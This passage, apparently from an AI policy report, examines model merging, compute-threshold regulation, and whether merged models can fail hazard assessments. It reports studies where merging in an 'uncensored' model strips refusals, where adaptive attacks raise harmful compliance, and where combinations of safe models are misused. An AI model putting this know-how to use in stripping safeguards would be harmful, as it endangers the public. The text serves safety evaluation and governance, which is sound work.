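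### What the extra operations buy

A merged model whose components took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train may be less capable than a single model trained with that amount. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) evaluated 10,866 merged models to measure how much each additional specialist contributes. They made nine specialists from each of seven Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters: five for branches of mathematics, three for sciences and one for code. They then merged sets of one to nine specialists by four methods, including plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.

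Their measure was the loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Averaged over the possible sets of specialists, the loss closely followed

L(N, k) = L_floor(N) + A(N) / (k + b),

where N is the number of parameters, k is the number of specialists and b is a small constant. The first term is a floor that the loss approaches as k grows. The second is the part that more specialists can remove. The floor falls as the base model gets larger:

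L_floor(N) = L_min + B × N^(−β),

with L_min, B and β estimated from the data. A(N) also tends to shrink with size, though less regularly.

With nine specialists, the merged model's average loss fell about 42%, from 0.739 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.430 at 32 billion. This means the geometric average of the probability it gave to the right token rose from 48% to 65%.

Adding specialists to a base model of fixed size brought quickly diminishing returns. Five specialists gave about 85% of the improvement that Wang and colleagues measured with all nine, and six gave about 90%. This follows from the formula, since if b is zero, the second specialist removes half of A(N), while the ninth removes only 1/72 of it.

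A simplified version of their proof explains where this pattern comes from. Take a single parameter, and suppose that the specialists' changes to it have mean μ and variance σ². The average of k randomly chosen changes also has mean μ, but its variance is only σ²/k. If the loss near the base model has value L_0, slope g and curvature h, the expected loss after plain averaging is approximately

L_0 + gμ + ½hμ² + hσ²/(2k).

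Only the last term depends on k. Adding specialists brings the merge closer to the base model plus their average change, but cannot take it past that point. The loss therefore stops falling at a floor that depends on the base model, so more specialists cannot substitute for a larger base. Better specialists might also lower the floor, since they would change μ, but Wang and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed, so their formula does not cover that possibility.

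The comparison between model size and number of specialists does not hold compute constant, however. A 32-billion-parameter model has 64 times as many parameters as a 0.5-billion-parameter one, and pretraining it on the same text takes about 64 times the compute. In the counting example, the four specialists add only 50% to the base model's compute. Using that 4 × 10^24 FLOP on the base model instead would allow it to be about 22% larger and trained on 22% more text. We can't use the scaling law to determine which option would help more, because it leaves out the compute spent on each specialist.

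It also describes randomly chosen specialists, whereas someone with a purpose would choose particular ones. That choice matters most in small merges. At 32 billion parameters, the difference in loss between the best and worst choice was about 0.086 with one specialist and about 0.015 with eight.

A lower average loss over nine domains is consistent with the earlier finding that specialists lose more of their skill in larger merges. A new specialist can reduce the average while making the merge worse in a domain that an existing specialist already covered.

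The law fits merges built on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and on the Gemma 2 family. It also holds for a wider set of 16 specialists on the smaller Llama, including Japanese and medical ones. The largest models tested, at 72 billion parameters, are close in size to the base model in the counting example, but they provide little evidence about much larger models. The proof assumes equal weights, so it doesn't cover merges with tuned weights. The law also doesn't apply to routing, which involves no averaging.

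The law's most important limit is that it predicts loss, not benchmark scores. The Llama merges' benchmark scores improved until the merges contained about three specialists, then levelled off. Wang and colleagues do not claim that these scores follow the law.

### Experts trained independently

If specialists could supply most of the compute, adding up their budgets would matter far more. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) discusses this as "compute structuring", its term for splitting or altering computing jobs to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where structuring means breaking up large transactions to stay below reporting limits.

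They distinguish jobs that run one after another, jobs that run side by side, and jobs disguised as something else. They put independently trained experts in the second group, with Branch-Train-MiX as their example. They write that it is "currently not known" whether such approaches would scale to frontier models, or how efficient they would be.

Structuring implies an intention to avoid rules, which most people who train specialists separately do not have. FlexOlmo's developers, for instance, wanted to keep contributors' data private. Under a counting rule like the EU's, the total is the same whatever the motive, so nobody has to prove intent.

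Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic about detecting deliberate structuring. They assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, and propose that these companies verify their customers, record basic facts about large jobs and report them to a central body, which would add up the compute of related jobs. They leave open the case of experts trained independently. If training experts this way proved workable at the frontier, they think regulators might need verification built into the hardware. Until then, they recommend that governments follow the research closely and revisit their methods regularly.

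Later experiments have not settled the question of scale. FlexOlmo's seven experts trained on 50 billion tokens each, or roughly 10^22 FLOP in total, a thousandth of the EU threshold. Cohere's Command A is much larger, but all its specialists started from one instruction-following model, so their separate training was probably a small part of the total.

Separate budgets also may not combine efficiently. They make up a large share of the total only if the specialists train for a long time after splitting from their common base. Experiments have given mixed results on whether longer training harms merges, and even the longest runs were extended fine-tuning, which is very different from an eighth of a pretraining run. Routing might work better than merging for specialists that have diverged widely.

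### Strong models below the threshold

Premise 1 is reassuring only if models below a threshold are always weak, which is no longer a safe assumption for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published data on how Anthropic trains its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Many took "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. The post adds that the figures include training after pretraining.

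A frontier model can therefore stay below the states' threshold without any merging. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

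The disclosure does not show that frontier models fall below 10^25, so it is weaker evidence against the EU's threshold. It also covers most Claude models, but not all. A commenter, backslashN, called the news bad for international agreements based on verifying compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

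Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more capability from the same compute. Seferis and Fist cite an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP in two years.

Better training methods are a larger problem for compute thresholds than merging is. In the counting example, the four specialists raised the distinct compute from 8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 1.5. Algorithmic progress at threefold a year has the same effect in under five months. Even this comparison overstates the effect of merging, because it assumes that compute divided among four specialists is worth as much as the same compute in one training run.

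Small training runs may still gain less from algorithmic progress than frontier runs do. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements help little at low compute and more as compute grows. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. This limits how strong a model trained with little compute can become, but the limit is weaker for a base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the larger scale.

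Anthropic's data are another reason for caution about judging ability by loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the two companies measure loss on different text and the index scores come from different test settings. Still, reinforcement learning can evidently add ability that pretraining loss does not reflect. Wang and colleagues measured loss on worked solutions in each specialist's field, which is closer to the skills that matter here, but a merge whose loss has levelled off could still differ from another in what it can do.

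Some proposals would stop counting compute one model at a time. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, so a company can train each model with fairly little compute and still use an enormous amount overall. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the total compute an AI company uses for work that improves capabilities. Such a limit would cover every specialist the company trained and would count the base model once.

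A compute limit on each company would not cover someone who merges public specialist models from four unconnected developers, since each developer could be within its own limit. To cover that case, regulators need either to count the compute used to train the source models toward the merged model's total, as the EU does, or to test the merged model itself.

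## Can models that each pass a hazard assessment fail it once combined?

Models that each pass a hazard assessment could fail it once combined, for two reasons. Merging can produce a model with a combination of abilities that none of the originals had, and it can weaken the refusals that kept an already capable model from helping. Researchers have measured how merging affects refusals, but nobody appears to have published a test that merges specialists in a hazardous field and measures what the resulting model can do.

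### What a hazard assessment measures

A full assessment usually covers what the model knows, whether it can carry out multi-step tasks, how much it helps a person, and how well its safeguards hold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, covers all four for biological weapons. The company made Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, by distilling two experts into one student. Beam is thus a rare combined model whose developer published a detailed hazard assessment.

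| What the test measures | Test | Beam's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 100 questions on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0% correct | Highest of 13 open models; reference score for human experts 31% |
| Multi-step tasks | 10 biological design tasks, using software tools | 82.1% of completed attempts passed | Eleventh of 13 |
| Help to a person | Beginners write a laboratory plan in five hours | Average score 0.4 | 6.6 with Kimi K3, another open model |
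| Safeguards | 398 high-risk biology requests | 64.6% refused | Second of 13 |

Beam ranked first on the knowledge test but eleventh on the design tasks, so a high score on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Models can also easily get scores that sound expert-level on knowledge tests. All 13 models beat the human reference score, yet hardly any of the beginners in the trial produced a useful plan.

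That trial came closest to measuring real harm, but it was small. Ten people used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would fall from 6.6 to about 1.1. Reflection AI concluded only that neither model gives beginners material help. A trial of this size could easily miss the effect of combining two models. If a combination raised the share of users who succeed from 10% to 20%, a group of ten would average two successes instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

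The help a model gives also depends on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, explains that people acting alone mainly gain information and troubleshooting support but lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can act on the same information by pooling skills and equipment. The review recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Separate scores would be especially useful for combinations because they would show which models have complementary strengths.

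Developers then compare the results with a threshold, so what counts as passing depends on which threshold applies to the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of that judgement, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as past the lower threshold, so its tests now focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

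### Unable to help or unwilling to help

A model can pass a hazard assessment because it lacks the ability to help, or because it can help but refuses. Anthropic's models include examples of both. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 lighter cyber safeguards than its strongest models because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at cyber tasks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5, a far more capable model, with almost all biology queries blocked.

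Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show the difference most clearly because they have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic measures underlying ability on Mythos 5.1 and what the public experiences on Fable 5.1. During training, it also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and some outside testers examine the model with and without refusal training.

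A parent model that passes a hazard assessment only because it refuses can be much more capable than one that passes because it is weak. If merging preserves its ability but removes its refusals, the combined model could fail even if merging creates no new ability. The argument about merging therefore applies to a wider range of parents than it seemed to.

Testing each parent's ability without its refusals would remove this gap, since the strong parent would then fail the assessment on its own. This matters most for models with public weights. Fable 5's safeguards include filters that Anthropic runs around the model, which stay in place as long as Anthropic controls access. An open model's refusals are part of its weights, which merging changes.

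### Ability: only indirect evidence

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes cybersecurity as a largely unexplored area for merging, and there seems to be no published merge of models specialized in chemical or biological hazards. Evidence about what merged models can do therefore comes from work on harmless skills and from a few tests of hazardous knowledge that were designed for other purposes.

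Given the harmless experiments, a combined model would probably keep most of its parents' abilities, particularly with routing or distillation. Beam is consistent with this, as the student scored within five points of the expert it learned from on all ten coding, mathematics and science tests for which Reflection AI compares them. But the company gives hazard scores only for the finished model, so we can't tell whether combining the experts raised those scores. Also, one expert specialised in reasoning and tool use and the other in conversation and safety, so they did not have complementary hazardous skills.

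*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merged models' scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers merged chat models with the base models they came from, in proportions from 10% to 90%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored between 60% and 62% throughout. This result is reassuring about one common kind of merge, but both parents had acquired nearly all their knowledge in the same pretraining, so there was little separate knowledge to combine.

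The same may be true of many specialists. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, a language model Meta built for programming, correctly answered 78.1% of the WMDP biology questions and 64.6% of the chemistry questions. Llama 4 Maverick, a general model, scored 86.4% and 76.5%, while guessing would score 25%. A programming specialist can thus have most of a general model's knowledge of these subjects. Merging two such specialists would mostly combine two copies of the same knowledge, which testing either one would already reveal.

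Merging might affect cyber ability differently from knowledge of biology. Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill in Sonnet 5 probably came from general capabilities, since the company had not optimised the model for cyber tasks. If ordinary programming, reasoning and tool use are enough to produce cyber skill, merging specialists in those subjects could raise a cyber score even though none of them had trained on anything hazardous. Merges preserve these skills fairly well, and a computer can check much of the cyber work. A biological threat also requires physical work, which no merge can supply, and rare details that merging may lose.

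Merging could plausibly increase hazardous ability, especially for work that can be split into separate steps. But an increase is not certain, since the combined adapters failed to link facts they had learned separately.

### What merging does to refusal

There is much more direct evidence on refusal. *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that merging specialists into a safety-trained model without special precautions can make it less safe. The paper measured safety by classifying the model's answers to a fixed list of harmful prompts.

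Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the question more systematically in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They took three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and merged each separately with a harmless mathematics specialist and with an "uncensored" model, one altered to stop it refusing requests. Using four merging methods and five mixing strengths, they produced 120 merged models. The table shows how often the models complied with 400 harmful requests. A response counted as compliance only if two automated judges both rated it unsafe.

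| Chat model | Before merging | Merged with mathematics specialist | Merged with uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The choice of parent models mattered far more than the merging method, since the four methods gave compliance rates within 3.5 points of one another. On Qwen and Llama, merging in the uncensored specialist greatly weakened refusals, but merging in the harmless mathematics specialist did not. The apparent improvement on those two models is probably not real, because Ma and colleagues traced most of it to the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. On Mistral, whose refusals were already weak, even the mathematics specialist weakened them further.

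They then used 50 of the requests to test whether the models still refused when an attacker adapted and kept trying. The Qwen and mathematics merges complied with 10% to 24% of these requests when asked once and 28% to 38% under attack. The matching Llama merges complied with 4% to 8% when asked once and no more than 12% under attack. A merge based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma complied with 2% when asked once, the lowest rate of any model they tried, but with 60% under a different attack.

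The merged models inherited these weaknesses from their parents. Unmerged Gemma complied with 64% of harmful requests under the same attack, and unmerged Qwen complied with 48% under the attack used on its merges. The simple test had missed the weaknesses in the parent models too. Asking each harmful question only once could therefore lead assessors to wrongly pass both a parent model and its merge.

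In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (July 2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues show that some safety skills can be much more likely than others to survive merging. They trained two specialists from a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, one to refuse harmful prompts and the other to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and then merged the two with equal weights.

| Model | Correct harm level (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
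|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Four merges | 0.6–12.9 | 81.1–85.3 | 72.9–81.0 |

The merges kept at least 92% of the refusal specialist's performance but no more than 17% of the classifier's. Even the best merge scored only 12.9% on the classifier's task, below the 25% expected from guessing among four levels. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not directly oppose each other. But the refusal specialist's vector was four to five times as large as the classifier's in every layer, partly because the refusal specialist was trained on 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000.

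When Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, three of the four methods still lost the classifier's skill. The fourth, which drops some changes at random before merging, now refused only 29.2% of harmful prompts and classified 20.0% correctly. Reducing the training data was enough to make a merge that had refused most attacks refuse few of them. These results come from one small model and one pair of skills, but they count against any general rule about whether refusal survives merging.

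Broad refusals can also obscure a model's abilities. If a model merged from a refusal specialist and a biology specialist declined almost every biology question, it would score low on a hazard test regardless of how much biology ability it had kept, and later training could bring that ability out again.

Distillation caused a smaller loss in Beam. Its alignment expert was the teacher for all safety prompts, yet refusal of harmful requests fell by 4.4% in relative terms during distillation, while willingness to answer harmless ones rose by 9.9%. The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. If the 4.4% is measured from the expert's rate, the expert had refused or redirected about 93%, so the share of harmful requests that got through rose by more than half, from about 7% to 11%.

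Reflection AI also checked for what it calls "split-braining", in which a combined model behaves like one expert or the other depending on how the prompt looks. It hid hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversation, and the model still solved them. But models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved as the alignment expert would. These tests covered reasoning and format, not hazardous requests. If refusal depended on similar cues, a combined model could refuse hazardous requests less reliably in the middle of a long technical task than in conversation, so testers would need to check both settings.

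### Added risk over models already available

A common objection is that a combination matters only if it's more dangerous than what people can already get. On this view, there's little reason to merge two 7-billion-parameter specialists when a much stronger general model is free to download.

Some developers' standards compare a model's risk with that of similar models. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber weapons and for loss of control. It defines "Limited" as meaning that the model does not materially change the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threats, relative to comparable open models. Beam could score highest on a test of pathogen knowledge and still be rated Limited because four other models scored within one point of it.

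The objection is strong against most merges in the research literature, which use small models and usually gain a few points over the strongest parent. The gap between a small specialist and a leading general model is far larger. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* makes a similar argument. It calls a public base model the "safety floor" and reasons that merging a chat model back towards its own base adds no new risk, because anyone could already use the base. That holds for merging a model with its own base, but it doesn't extend to merging two specialists that each learned something the base lacked.

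Comparing a combined model with the strongest general models is not enough on its own. The strongest models often have safeguards and restricted access, so a weaker combined model could add risk by answering questions that they refuse. The right comparison is with the help a person can actually obtain. The baseline also rises with each more capable model. If ten successive models each raised a hazard score by three points, each increase might look immaterial, but the total would still have risen by 30 points.

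A relative standard also shows only that a model is no worse than its rivals, not that it is safe. If the available models were already dangerous, a combination that matched them would pass. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimates both the absolute risk from the company's models and the marginal risk given that other companies' models exist. A combined model could fail an assessment of absolute risk while passing one of marginal risk.

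### How to test a million combinations

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) concluded in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time is inadequate. Testing every combination is impossible in practice, because the number of combinations roughly doubles with each new model. A set of n models has 2^n subsets. Leaving out the empty set and the n single models gives

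2^n − n − 1.

Twenty models give 1,048,576 − 20 − 1 = 1,048,555 combinations of two or more, not counting different merging methods or mixing weights. Testing every combination in a trial like Beam's, with ten people spending five hours on each model, would take more than 52 million participant-hours. Testers have three more practical options, and each misses something different.

**Testing likely combinations.** Twenty models form only 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. These small sets deserve priority because merges of many specialists tend to keep less of each one's skill. For weight merging, testers can also skip combinations of models that don't share a base. They might test pairs that often give conflicting answers last, because disagreement between parents moderately predicted damage in Gilestro's experiments.

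Even 190 human trials would be too many, so quicker tests have to come first. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) suggests that a score above some level could flag a model for fuller evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. The same threshold could help select which merges to evaluate further. But WMDP measures knowledge, which Beam's results show can be a poor predictor of performance on multi-step work.

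Testing the finished system avoids the need for prediction, because testers examine the model that people will use. Reflection AI tested Beam this way. The results on refusal suggest that such a test should first measure what the model can do with refusals set aside, then measure refusal against persistent attempts and in several kinds of task. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends a similar approach that combines standard tests with automated attacks. It adds that a merged model's safety may vary with its level of capability, so an overall safety average isn't enough.

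The difficulty is finding someone to assess the combined model. A large company can test its own, but a hobbyist who merges two public models in a few minutes probably can't run a hazard assessment. A pass also applies only to the system that was tested, so it no longer holds if, for example, a developer replaces one expert in a routed system.

One option is to leave a safety margin on each component. A specialist would pass only if it fell far enough below the dangerous level that some gain from merging would still be safe. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026, used a similar margin for single models. It allowed Anthropic to release a model with standard safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Unlike the other two options, a margin lets developers assess a specialist without knowing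 what other people will merge it with.

Choosing the size of the margin is hard. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer for the growth of its models. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). Predicting the effect of unknown merges is probably harder than predicting the growth of one's own model.

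A margin on the final outcome can also fail completely. In the earlier four-step example, the specialists almost never finished the job alone, so no sensible margin would have excluded them, yet their merged model usually finished it. A margin works better when testers score each stage separately, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends for other reasons.

Evaluators can also use stage scores to rule out many combinations without building them. Suppose a harmful task has three stages and needs a score of 70 in each. The scores below are invented.

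| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 85 | 40 | 75 |
| Specialist B | 45 | 80 | 50 |
| Specialist C | 60 | 55 | 62 |
| Best of A and B | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Best of A and C | 85 | 55 | 75 |
| Best of B and C | 60 | 80 | 62 |

Each specialist falls short in at least one stage, so all three pass individually. A and B together cover every stage. A and C are 15 points short in stage 2, and B and C are short in two stages. If testers allow a five-point margin in case a merged model outscores its best parent, they need to test only the combinations that contain both A and B.

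For a larger set, let M_j be the best score that any model in it achieves at stage j, T_j the score that stage requires, and d the allowance for gains from merging. If

M_j + d < T_j

for even one essential stage, no combination in the set should be able to complete the task. Twenty assessments could then clear all 1,048,555 combinations. The calculation also covers a person who uses the models in turn, since that person can do no better at a stage than the best model available for it, apart from what they know themselves. If A and B merged with a retention of 90%, the merged model would score 67.5 in stage 3 and fail, but a person switching between them would still have A's 75.

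The method's reliability depends on the allowance d. On hard tests, merged models have usually beaten their best parent by a few points at most, but the merge for Japanese mathematics gained far more because each parent lacked one of the skills the test needed. An allowance of five points would be enough only if each stage depended on a single skill. The stage scores would also have to measure ability without refusals, because otherwise a strong model that refuses would score like a weak one.

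Finally, somebody needs to see all the models' hazard scores. A company can compare its own models, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover all the models it has deployed. Nobody has a similar overview of public specialist models from unconnected developers, many of whom have never run a hazard assessment.
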